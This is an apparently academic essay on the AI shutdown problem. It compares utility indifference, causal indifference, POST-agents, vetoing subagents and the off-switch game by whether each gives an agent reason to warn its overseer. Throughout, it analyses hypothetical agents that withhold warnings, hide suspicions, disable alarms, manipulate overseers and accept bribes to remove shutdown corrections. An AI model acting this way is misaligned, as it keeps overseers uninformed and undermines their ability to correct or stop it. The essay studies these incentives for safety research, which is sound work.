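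Sharing a suspicion works like installing an alarm only if the overseer investigates. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance of harm and tells the overseer. If the overseer decides whether to press the button without investigating, a press is equally likely whether the task is safe or harmful. The cases without a press then contain the same mix of safe and harmful tasks as before, so the agent gains nothing. If the overseer investigates and presses only on finding harm, the report is worth +3 to the careful agent and −5 to the hasty one. The hasty agent therefore has a reason to hide its suspicions from an overseer who can check them.

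### Recomputing the correction

The three-step model needs only one correction because the agent makes one observation. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with many actions and observations would need a separate correction for every partial history (every sequence of actions and observations up to some point).

For warnings, the outcome then depends on whether the agent or the overseer learns of the harm first, though this is again an inference from the definition. Suppose the careful agent learns that the task is harmful before the overseer reacts. Its compensation for a press is then 4, because that is what it now expects from continuing. Its overall expectation is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, the same as if there were no alarm. If it learns of the harm only when the button is pressed, its compensation is 10 and so is its overall expectation. The careful agent gains 1.2 by letting the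 alarm reach the overseer before it looks at the result. A hasty agent that can't disable the alarm has the opposite incentive, because looking first raises its compensation for a stopped harmful task to 20 and its overall expectation from 10 to 12.

Arbital describes a more general difficulty with recalculating the correction over time. If the agent's current utility function doesn't account for later recalculations, the agent will disapprove of its future self using a different correction. The careful agent, for example, would expect 10 for a stopped harmful task and have reason to prevent a recalculation that cut this to 4. If the utility function does account for them, the agent is consistent but, like the agent in the construction example, makes no effort to preserve its ability to shut down.

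Armstrong's original proposal avoids managing the news in another way, by tying the correction to a random event that can block the shutdown. It compares worlds where the coin came up tails only with other tails worlds, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. In the warning example, the careful agent expects 8.8 with or without the alarm, and the hasty agent expects 12, assuming the overseer does nothing further if the shutdown fails to take effect. Both incentives disappear, provided the agent can't influence the random event.

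However, Soares and colleagues object that this agent acts as if it had incorrect beliefs and so takes bad gambles. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an agent that receives a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward.

For *unriggable* events, whose probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows, Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that fixing the reward makes an agent act as if the event were impossible. A coin toss can be unriggable, but a press by an overseer who responds to reports can't, because the agent changes its probability by reporting or staying silent. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the cases in which informing the overseer would matter.

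Their method for switching between rewards computes the compensation at the switch, from the whole history up to that point. In the warning example, that history includes the press and whatever the agent can infer from it. When the alarm leads to a press, the careful agent can infer that the task was harmful, so it gets 4 instead of 10. This leaves the careful agent with no incentive to install the alarm and the hasty agent with no incentive to disable it. Holtman's agent also computes the balance when someone presses the button, and he claims his design avoids some of the manipulation incentives that Soares and colleagues describe.

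A later formalism, *Indifference*, applies a correction at every time step, so that the agent always plans as if its current reward function will never change. It also covers multiple agents. In its example, two self-driving cars are training for a race on an icy track, and human controllers remotely brake any car that skids. Each car is indifferent to being braked itself, but it learns to force its rival onto the ice so that the controllers will slow the rival down. A car could also get its rival braked by reporting, truthfully or not, that the rival was skidding. The formalism also corrects each car's reward for changes to the other's, which removes the reason to make such a report, even a true one.

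Computing the compensation late can also give the agent a reason to avoid the button or withhold a warning. In Carey's games, the compensation for shutting down equals the utility the agent would expect on reaching the button, so it can still gain by avoiding the button. Suppose the overseer responds to the alarm by first restricting the agent's database access and then pressing the button. By the time the button is pressed, continuing is worth only 5 to the neutral agent, so it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 with the alarm and 10 without it, which makes its incentive to inform −1.

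Armstrong's version can fail in a similar way. *All the indifference designs* points out that this version compares a successful press with an attempted press that fails to take effect, and that people whose press failed may behave very differently from people who chose not to press. If people would cut the power after a failed press, continuing is worth 0 and the neutral agent's incentive falls to −2, the same as before the correction.

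Soares and colleagues suggest replacing the conditional calculation with a counterfactual one. The agent would then calculate what would happen if nobody pressed the button, and it would count the harmful tasks even when an alarm would have led the overseer to stop them. This would remove both the careful agent's reason to install the alarm and the hasty agent's reason to disable it, but *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* argues that such an agent would still make bad bets.

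## Causal indifference: ignoring one's influence on the overseer

Causal indifference implements the counterfactual calculation that Soares and colleagues suggested. A causally indifferent agent evaluates its plans as if something beyond its control had already settled the overseer's order. Its actions may well affect the order, but it ignores this effect when evaluating them. The agent therefore has no reason to give a warning that would only change the overseer's order.

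### Conditioning and intervening

A utility-indifferent agent *conditions* on the button not being pressed, which means it considers only the cases where nobody pressed it. *Intervening* means preventing a press in every case. If someone jammed the button so that the overseer couldn't press it, one task in five would still be harmful, because jamming the button doesn't protect the backups.

In a causal model, each variable has a function that computes its value from its causes and some random noise. Let $H$ be the overseer's order, with $H=0$ for a press and $H=1$ for permission to continue. The operator *do* denotes an intervention. Here, $do(H=1)$ replaces the function for $H$ with the constant 1 and leaves every other function unchanged. The effects of the order change accordingly, but its causes, such as the state of the backups and what the overseer believes about them, do not.

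In the formalisation by Carey and Everitt, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_N \mid do(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_S \mid do(H=0)].$$

The policy covers both the agent's first decision and its response to the order. The shutdown utility $U_S$ is $-k$ if the agent or any of its subagents keeps running, and 0 otherwise.

In the model, the agent's first decision influences the overseer's order, which influences the agent's second decision. That decision influences whether the agent shuts down, which affects the overseer's utility. Under the causal indifference objective, the agent still responds to the order, but it plans as if nothing it did beforehand could change which order it receives.

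*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor, gets the same effect with a three-sided die. Depending on the roll, a hidden mechanism blocks the button (with a tiny probability), presses it (with the same probability), or lets it work normally. The agent receives $U_N$ only if the mechanism blocked the button, $U_S$ only if the mechanism pressed it, and nothing otherwise. Pushing the button changes nothing in the two cases where the agent receives utility, so the agent has no reason to push it or to stop someone else from doing so.

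### What the intervention repairs

Causal indifference removes the agent's incentive to manage the news. The agent that could build an arm to press its own button on tails now expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 whether or not it builds the arm, so it has no reason to build one.

The second term of the objective gives the agent a reason to prepare for a press. The utility-indifferent agent left the faulty crane brake alone, but a causally indifferent agent repairs it, because repairing it scores 9.99 + 0 and leaving it broken scores 10 − 1,000. For the same reason, it avoids building subagents that nobody can stop.

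If the agent can't repair the brake but the overseer can, the agent also has a reason to report the fault. The report is valuable because it can lead to the repair, not because it can affect the order. This is an inference from the objective, and it partly restores the informal criterion on repair and notification.

The agent has an incentive to report a fault only when the fault lies between the order and the shutdown. In the version with the die, the intervention acts on the button itself, so the agent has no reason to report that the button sticks when the overseer pushes it. If the designers treated the overseer's push as the order instead, a sticking button would lie between the order and the shutdown, so the agent would have a reason to report it.

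### What a warning is worth

A warning about the task doesn't help the agent shut down. If its only effect is to change the order, its value is zero for all three agents from the database example. The figures below follow from the objective, though Carey and Everitt don't calculate them. The figures omit the second term, which is 0 in every case because each agent shuts down when told to.

| Agent | Silence | Alarm, conditioning on no press | Alarm, intervening to prevent a press | Incentive to inform under causal indifference |
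|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Careful | 8.8 | 10 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Hasty | 12 | 10 | 12 | 0 |

If installing the alarm lowers $U_N$ by 0.01, all three agents have an incentive of −0.01 and stay silent. This is still true once they know that the task is harmful, since each then expects the same utility from continuing whether or not it has reported the harm.

Causal indifference leaves the hasty agent's overseer better off than utility indifference does, because the agent will no longer give up anything to disable an existing alarm. The careful agent's overseer is worse off, losing a warning worth 2, because that agent's only reason to install an alarm was to manage the news. In their review of earlier work, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that causal indifference does not give the agent an incentive to properly inform the human.

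The agent also fails to learn from the overseer's decisions. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* points out that the agent accepts bad bets because it treats the state of the button as unrelated to what people intended. Suppose the alarm works and, before the overseer decides, someone offers the agent a bet that costs 0.1 and pays 1 if the task goes ahead and turns out to be harmful. The agent values the bet at 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = +0.1 and accepts, but it can never win because the overseer stops every harmful task.

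### When the overseer can do more than press the button

The second problem in the post matters more for warnings. If people press the button and it doesn't work, they may attack the agent by other means, such as bombs. The agent plans for the case where the button doesn't work, so it has a reason to prevent the attack, perhaps by psychologically manipulating people. Telling people not to attack after a failed press might help, but according to the post, this solution is brittle and unrealistic.

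Keeping people uninformed would also prevent the attack. Let $r$ be the probability that an overseer who knows of the harm cuts the power if the button fails. In the warning example, the alarm changes the neutral agent's expected utility by $-2r$, the careful agent's by $-0.8r$ and the hasty agent's by $-4r$. If $r = 1$, these are the incentives the agents had before any correction. Even a 5% chance gives the neutral agent an incentive of $-0.1$, or $-0.5$ once it knows that the task is harmful.

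Other responses by the overseer can give an agent a reason to warn. Suppose an overseer who hears the alarm and can't stop the transfer would first copy the backups to a safe place. This would turn a harmful transfer into an ordinary one worth 10. The careful agent then gains 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2 from the alarm. Once it knows of the harm, it gains 6 from a report, whereas under utility indifference it lost its incentive to report at that point. The hasty agent loses 0.2 × (20 − 10) = 2 from the alarm, because copying the backups slows the transfer.

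Whether the agent informs the overseer therefore depends on what the overseer would do with the information if they couldn't press the button. If pressing the button is the only way the overseer would respond, the agent doesn't warn them.

### Manipulation as a side effect

Example 25, in an appendix to Carey and Everitt's paper, describes a case in which both kinds of indifference leave the overseer worse off than if the agent had shut down. The overseer wants the agent either to continue ($L=1$) or to shut down ($L=0$), with equal probability. The agent first decides whether to manipulate the overseer ($D_1=1$) or not ($D_1=0$). After receiving the order, it decides whether to shut down. Without manipulation, the overseer presses the button exactly when they want a shutdown. With manipulation, a random event $\varepsilon$, which has probability 1/2, can stop an overseer who wants a shutdown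 from asking for one.

The agent's normal utility is 1 for continuing, plus a small amount $\gamma$ if it manipulates the overseer. After a press, it loses utility by continuing. Given no press, the utility-indifferent agent therefore expects $1+\gamma$ if it manipulates and 1 if it doesn't. The causally indifferent agent makes the same comparison under $do(H=1)$, and expects to obey under $do(H=0)$ whether or not it manipulates. Both agents manipulate the overseer, however small $\gamma$ is, and then obey every order they receive. In a quarter of cases, the overseer wants a shutdown but never asks for it. Carey and Everitt give the overseer's expected utility as −1/4, compared with 0 for shutting down.

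The formulas in the example don't produce this figure. They define the order as $H = l \land (d_1 \lor \varepsilon)$ and the overseer's utility as $s(3l-4)$, where $s$ is 1 if the agent continues and 0 if it shuts down. With these definitions, manipulation makes the overseer's orders match their wishes, and a manipulative agent leaves the overseer with a utility of −1/2. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, reprints the same formulas.

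A likely correction is $H = l \lor (d_1 \land \varepsilon)$ with utility $s(4l-3)$, which fits the verbal description and gives the stated total. Continuing then gives a utility of +1 to an overseer who wants it and −3 to one who doesn't (the paper's text has −4). The overseer's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = −1/4 with manipulation and 0.5 × 1 = +1/2 without it. The agent makes the same choice under either set of formulas.

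The example also applies to silence, although Carey and Everitt don't use it that way. Let $D_1=0$ mean sending a report and $D_1=1$ mean staying silent, and let $\gamma$ be the effort saved by not writing. If an overseer who receives no report misses half of the cases they would have wanted to stop, the numbers are the same as before. The agent stays silent even if this saves very little effort, and the overseer expects −1/4 instead of +1/2.

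The agent doesn't act *in order to* change the overseer's decision in either version. It manipulates or stays silent for the sake of $\gamma$, and the mistaken order is a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) holds that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental in achieving utility, and the mistaken order is not. A causally indifferent agent can therefore let every harmful task go ahead without deceiving anyone, under the intention-based definition of deception.

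### Why the cut removes both reasons

Causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decisions, its utility and the variables between them as a network of arrows, make the trade-off easier to see. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to define an *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has when it can influence its utility by way of some variable $X$. Formally, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative action $a$ satisfies

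$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_a} \mid \text{obs}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{obs}],$$

where $\text{obs}$ is what the agent observes before deciding. The left-hand side is the agent's expected utility if $X$ alone took the value it would have had after $a$, while the agent otherwise followed its policy.

The uncorrected neutral agent has this incentive over the overseer's order. Its best policy is to stay silent, from which it expects 10. It would expect 8 if only the order changed to what it would have been after an alarm. The difference shows that the order matters to the agent, but the definition doesn't distinguish between influencing it by lying and by telling the truth.

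Everitt and colleagues also give a test that uses only the diagram. A diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive over $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to $X$ and on to the utility. Causal indifference removes the arrow from the agent's first decision to the order, so the agent can have no such incentive over it. True and false warnings both influence the order through that arrow, so without it the agent loses its reason to send either.

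*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) distinguishes the variables an agent has an incentive to control from those it has an incentive to respond to. A causally indifferent agent responds to the overseer's order without trying to control it, as the shutdown problem seems to require. To inform the overseer, however, the agent would need a reason to make the *overseer* respond to the facts.

### Whether a different cut could keep warnings

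Causal indifference is a special case of the more general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). The paper calls parts of the world *delicate* if an agent shouldn't use them as a means to an end. A user's political beliefs are delicate, for example, because it is hard to say what they ought to be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. A path-specific objective scores each action by its effects on the agent's utility that don't pass through the delicate parts. It does this by giving those parts the values they would have had under some default action.

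Making an honest report the default does not protect warnings. Suppose the delicate part is the overseer's order and shutdown is worth 0 to the neutral agent. If silence is the default, the agent expects 10 from silence and 9.99 from a report. If a report is the default, the agent plans as if the overseer had received the warning and would stop harmful tasks whatever the agent does, so it expects 8 from silence and 7.99 from a report. The incentive to inform is −0.01 in both cases, so the agent stays silent.

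Farquhar and colleagues state that their method removes only the incentive to influence the delicate part. An agent may still affect it systematically as a side effect, as in Example 25. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influences are unlikely to do much damage. People's political beliefs may be fairly stable. An overseer's knowledge of a task fits the method less well, because the overseer starts out without the fact they need and stays ignorant of it if the agent leaves their beliefs alone.

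A more selective cut could block the influence of lies but not of warnings if the two travelled through different channels. Suppose the agent can send written messages, which may be false, or switch on a monitor that can show only the real state of the backups. The designers could cut the causal path from the messages to the order and keep the path from the monitor. The agent would then gain nothing by lying. But keeping the monitor's path restores the agent's original stake in the order, so the neutral agent's incentive to switch on the monitor is −2 in advance and −10 once it knows that the task is harmful.

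The path determines which influences count, and the agent's payoffs determine whether it wants to use them. If shutdown were worth 12 to the agent, its incentive to switch on the monitor would be 0.2 × (12 − 10) = +0.4 in advance and +2 once it knew of the harm. It couldn't raise a false alarm, and false alarms were the main objection to a payoff above 10 in the original example. But it could gain 2 by destroying the backups itself and then switching on the monitor. The designers could also cut the path from the agent's actions to the backups, but an agent that placed some value on the backups would then lose its reason to protect them.

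Finer cuts are also harder to implement. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify the path-specific effects their method needs, except within a single time step. To separate a message's influence from a monitor's over a longer task, the designers would need a causal model of how the overseer forms beliefs. A bonus for reporting would avoid this difficulty because it reaches the agent without passing through the overseer's order.

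## Incomplete preferences, divided agents and protected shutdown terms

Under utility indifference, the agent's compensation for a button press has to change whenever its prospects do. Other designs are meant to make the agent's neutrality more robust by removing its preference between early and late shutdown, dividing it into parts that must agree, or giving it a reason to protect the correction.

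### Indifference and sane betting

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* gives one reason to look further by showing that no agent can always satisfy two plausible conditions without having circular preferences. Under *sane pure bets*, if two actions make a press of the shutdown button equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility. Under *weak indifference*, if one action has the higher expected utility both given a press and given no press, the agent prefers it, however it affects the chance of a press.

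The proof replaces the press with a war between Northland and Southland. The agent sends a courier to one of the countries with a bet on which country will win. The courier argues for peace so persuasively that the country he visits loses nine times in ten. He charges 0.1 to carry a bet against that country.

| Courier visits | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
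|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier is going to Northland, sane betting favours a bet on Southland. Weak indifference favours sending that bet to Southland instead, because this saves the fee whoever wins. If the courier is going to Southland, sane betting favours a bet on Northland, and weak indifference favours sending that bet to Northland, so the preferences form a circle.

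The proof doesn't discuss reports, but weak indifference can require an agent to withhold them. Suppose a report lowers the neutral agent's utility by 0.01. Silence is worth 10 without a press and 0 with one, while a report is worth 9.99 without a press and −0.01 with one. Silence is better in both cases, so an agent that is weakly indifferent with respect to this utility function must stay silent, no matter how likely the report is to stop a harmful task.

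### Preferential gaps

If an agent is indifferent between two options, a slight improvement to either one will make the agent prefer it. For example, if shutdown is as good as a finished transfer worth 10, then a transfer worth 11 is better than shutdown. An agent has a *preferential gap* between two options if it prefers neither and would still prefer neither after some improvement or worsening of one of them. Its preferences are *complete* if they contain no gaps.

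If an agent has complete preferences and ranks one finished transfer above another, it can be indifferent between shutdown and at most one of them. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that several theorems about agents' incentives to prevent or cause shutdown assume complete preferences. Thornley (2025) therefore proposes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that agents be trained to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is a whole course of events, and its length is the time until the agent receives the shutdown signal. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Preferences are defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

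This doesn't mean that the agent chooses at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent always gives some probability to each possible length, so its actions only shift probability between them. Someone who has no preference among the ice creams on a prize wheel won't pay to bias the spin. He uses the same reasoning to derive *Neutrality*: when two options can lead to the same set of lengths, the agent chooses one over the other if it is at least as good given every length and better given at least one.

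With further conditions, he derives a stronger principle, *Neutrality+*. The agent chooses option $X$ over option $Y$ whenever

$$\sum_l u_l(X_l) > \sum_l u_l(Y_l),$$

where $X_l$ is what $X$ leads to if the trajectory has length $l$, and $u_l$ measures utility among trajectories of that length. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the option. The POST-agent leaves these probabilities out. It may know that it can change when the overseer shuts it down, but it acts as though it can't. Designers can scale the functions $u_l$ so that it acts as if the lengths had any fixed set of probabilities.

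The POST-agent avoids the impossibility result by keeping weak indifference and giving up sane betting. Its incomplete preferences aren't enough on their own, because the proof never assumes complete preferences. Suppose an alarm makes the probability of a press 0.2, but the agent's fixed weights are 0.01 for a press and 0.99 for no press. A bet pays 1 if there is no press and loses 10 if there is one. The agent values this bet at 0.99 − 0.1 = +0.89, but its actual expected value is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2.

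### What a POST-agent reports

Thornley doesn't apply his conditions to warnings, so the following results are inferences. Let $w$ be the weight on trajectories in which the shutdown button isn't pressed, and $1-w$ the weight on those in which it is. If a report lowers utility by 0.01 in both, the neutral agent's incentive to inform is −0.01 for any $w$, whether it decides in advance or already knows of the harm, so neutrality alone is enough to make it stay silent.

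The careful and hasty agents again have a stake in which tasks go ahead. Without a press, the careful agent expects 8.8 from silence and 10 from an alarm, so its incentive to install a free alarm is $+1.2w$. The hasty agent's is $-2w$. Thornley acknowledges that POST-agents manage the news in this way but expects little trouble from it, because the agent has to use resources to bind itself before the news arrives, and the method that uses the fewest will probably be obvious to people. An alarm that uses only 0.01 in resources would not deter the careful agent. Thornley also expects many such agents to make the fairly benign commitment to shut down on all but the very best news. In the warning example, this resembles the alarm that sounds for both slow and harmful transfers, which leaves a trusting overseer with 2.5 instead of 4.

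POST does discourage active concealment. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent can build a robot covertly, or build it in plain sight with slightly fewer resources. The agent builds it in plain sight, even though people will then almost certainly shut the agent down at once.

Thornley's argument that POST-agents allow shutdown assumes that resisting always uses more resources than the alternatives. Withholding a warning saves resources, so if it counts as resistance, the assumption is false. Thornley expects the exceptions either to be overt and require few resources, or to be accidental, as when an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. Withholding a warning requires few resources but isn't overt. To deal with accidents, he proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, but these don't help an overseer who doesn't know that they should use one.

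The agent also has a reason to withhold information if the overseer would respond without using the shutdown signal. Thornley defines trajectory length by the signal so that a rubbish-collecting robot will still avoid being hit by cars, but this gives the robot the same reason to avoid a power cut. If the overseer would respond to the alarm by cutting the power, the neutral agent expects 8 instead of 10 among trajectories without a signal, and its incentive to inform falls to $-2w$.

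The training experiments don't test any of this. Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to move around small grids, and Cullen and colleagues extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and a language model. The agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Over a series of runs, its reward for a coin of value $c$ in run $i$ is

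$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, $a$ counts its earlier choices of the same length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, and $m$ is the most it could collect at that length. Repeating a length lowers the reward. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing lengths at random and collecting as much as it can at each.

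Cullen and colleagues measured *neutrality*, the randomness of the agent's choice of length, and *usefulness*, the share of the available coins it collected at the length it chose. In unfamiliar grids, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness. The language model scored 0.96 on neutrality and 1.0 on usefulness. These results are early evidence that training can produce the intended preferences, but they don't test reporting, because the grid agents could only move and the language model could only choose among five combinations of button and coin.

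### Two subagents with vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell, in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, build an agent out of two subagents. The normal subagent maximises $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid do(\text{unpressed}), \text{observations}]$ and the shutdown subagent maximises $\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid do(\text{pressed}), \text{observations}]$. Either subagent can veto an action, in which case the agent takes a default action.

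The normal subagent plans as though nobody will press the button, and the shutdown subagent plans as though someone will. Each is therefore willing to give the other full control if its own assumption turns out to be wrong. Until one of them takes control, the agent does nothing that either subagent expects to be worse than the default.

Neither subagent values a warning that only changes the chance of a button press, because both ignore that influence, as a causally indifferent agent does. The normal subagent loses 0.01 by sending the warning, and the shutdown subagent has no reason to bargain for it. Even if sending the warning is the default action, the subagents agree not to send it, because silence gives the normal subagent 10 instead of 9.99 and leaves the shutdown subagent no worse off.

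The subagents can agree to report some faults, although this too is an inference. The shutdown subagent plans as if the button will be pressed, so it expects to lose 1,000 if the crane's brake is broken. If the default action would avoid that loss, the shutdown subagent vetoes starting the crane until someone fixes the brake. The normal subagent then accepts a loss of 0.01 to have the brake repaired or the fault reported. A causally indifferent agent would leave the brake broken if doing so gained it more than 1,000 in $U_N$, but the veto prevents this.

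Wentworth and Lorell state that their proposal doesn't try to make the agent maintain the shutdown button or protect the people who operate it. A reply in the discussion below the post confirms that the shutdown subagent wouldn't veto removing the button, so it has no reason to insist on a report that the button itself is broken.

They are also unsure whether bets with outsiders could give the agent a reason to manipulate the button. The discussion suggests adding a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and trades against the other two, but leaves open whether this subagent would try to influence whether the button is pressed. If it did, its reports would depend on its bets. It would gain from any warning the overseer believed, true or false, if it had bet on a press, and from silence if it had bet against one.

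### Protecting the correction

Holtman keeps a correction term but places the agent's reward function inside the world it reasons about, where the agent or something else could change it. Before a press, the agent receives a reward $R'_N$, which is its normal reward plus a term $g$ that designers can use for further safety measures. After a press, it receives the shutdown reward $R_S$, with a one-off correction at the moment of the press:

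$$f_c = V(R'_N) - V(R_S).$$

Here $V(R)$ is the value the agent expects from that moment if it continues with reward $R$.

In the warning example, computing the correction when the button is pressed removes the careful and hasty agents' reasons to manage the news, as it did in Armstrong and O'Rourke's method for switching rewards. If sending the warning lowers the reward by 0.01, all three agents stay silent.

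The design works only if the universe contains no forces that can break the safety layer whatever the agent does, and if the agent loses something by pressing or disabling the button. In Holtman's car factory, an agent that would lose 1% of a time step's production by doing either leaves the button alone. If production stays the same, it may do either, and if production rises by 1%, it will do one of them. Designers face an awkward choice about warnings, because a small loss of production also gives the agent a reason not to send one.

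Holtman claims that the finished design satisfies a sixth desideratum of his own as well as the original five, none of which requires the agent to notify anyone. Nor does his definition of corrigibility, which requires only that the agent not resist attempts by authorised people to change its goals. He also cites a later paper of his in which an agent satisfies all the desiderata considered but is still less corrigible than he would like.

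The agent's incentive to protect its safety layer would lead it to report a threat to the layer if alerting the overseer were the easiest way to block the threat. But a large enough reward can outweigh this incentive. In one simulation, a cat offers the agent extra cars for removing its correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies to delay the press. It would have had a reason to hide the offer if telling the overseer would have driven the cat away. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, the cat would have to offer about 5,000 cars for the agent to accept.

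### Reasons that come from elsewhere

In all three designs, neutrality about the press does not itself give the agent a reason to report, but it leaves little to outweigh a reason from another source. Suppose the agent also values giving an honest warning, whatever the overseer then does. Without any correction, it would have to value the warning at more than 2 to install the alarm, and at more than 10 to report a harm it already knew about. As a POST-agent, it would have to value the warning at only slightly more than the 0.01 it loses by sending it.

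POST permits a preference of this kind, because it restricts only preferences between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley describes how designers might add preferences after deployment, using the example of an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance. The agent steals $2 instead of earning $1, even though the theft makes shutdown 99% likely. People shut it down and retrain it to care about avoiding illegal actions, and it then chooses to work. This method depends on people noticing the theft. If an agent instead leaves things out of its reports, the overseer may never learn that it needs retraining.

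## The off-switch game: a shared goal as a reason to inform

The designs so far are meant to remove the agent's stake in whether the button is pressed, which also removes its reason to send a warning that would only affect the press. The off-switch game instead gives the agent the overseer's payoff, so the agent wants harmful tasks to stop. Whether it also wants the overseer to know about them depends on what it can do without the overseer's help.

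### Three moves and one payoff

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a single decision about an action worth $u$ to the overseer. The overseer knows $u$, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the overseer, for a payoff of $u$.
2. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
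3. It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The overseer then either allows it, for a payoff of $u$, or presses the button, for a payoff of 0.

The agent and the overseer receive the same payoff. A rational overseer allows the action only if $u$ is at least 0, so deferring yields $\max(u,0)$. Compared with the better of the other two options, deferring gains the agent

$$D = \mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[u],0).$$

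This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks $u$ could be either above or below 0 (Theorem 1).

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's designers. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and believes that the booking's value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, asking is worth 40.5 and booking without asking is worth 40, so the assistant still gains by asking, but only by 0.5.

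The agent benefits because the overseer's decision depends on $u$. If the button were pressed at random, as if by lightning, deferring would never beat the better of acting and stopping. Real overseers fall somewhere between these extremes. For an agent whose beliefs about $u$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

$$D = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(u)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

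Here $\pi(u)$ is the probability that the overseer allows an action worth $u$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. The first term grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely the overseer's decisions follow $u$. The second is the agent's expected loss if the overseer overruled it at random. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

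### Free information, flowing one way

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. Neth sets out the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose an agent must choose an action $f$, and can first learn which of several mutually exclusive facts $E$ is true. Then

$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\geq\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[f].$$

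After learning the fact, the agent can still take whichever action looked best beforehand, so it can't expect to do worse by learning it. It expects to do better if some possible answer would change its choice. The theorem assumes that learning doesn't itself reduce the agent's utility, and that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by conditional probability.

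In the off-switch game, the relevant fact is whether $u$ is positive. The overseer already knows this, so nothing the agent could report about the action would improve the overseer's decision. When the agent defers, it tells the overseer only what it plans to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the agent and the overseer may have different information about the world, but in their example the agent lacks a key fact that the overseer has.

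Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make this direction explicit in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, where the human sends a message and the agent receives it. They show that the human has no incentive to deceive the agent, but the agent cannot send messages in their model. Garber, Subramani and colleagues observe in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that earlier theory assumes humans know everything the AI knows, and they study games in which the AI also has private information.

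### The quiet fix

In the warning example, only the agent can discover whether the task is harmful. Suppose it shares the overseer's payoffs of 5 for a safe task, −10 for a harmful one and 0 for a stopped one. The results below are inferences from these payoffs, not claims made in the papers.

The agent's incentive to inform then equals the warning's value to the overseer, which is +2 in advance and +10 once the agent knows that the task is harmful. The agent also has no reason to raise a false alarm, because it loses 5 if a safe task is stopped. No correction or fixed payoff for shutdown achieved all of this.

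However, these figures assume that a silent agent lets the task run. The off-switch game also allows the agent to stop. Before checking the backups, it could install a cut-out that halts harmful transfers automatically. Once it knows that the transfer is harmful, it could simply cancel it. Suppose a warning costs 0.01 more than either of these, because the overseer has to spend time reading it:

| | Decision in advance | Task known to be harmful |
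|---|---|---|
| Let the task run in silence | 2 | −10 |
| Warn the overseer | 3.99 | −0.01 |
| Stop a harmful task in silence | 4 | 0 |

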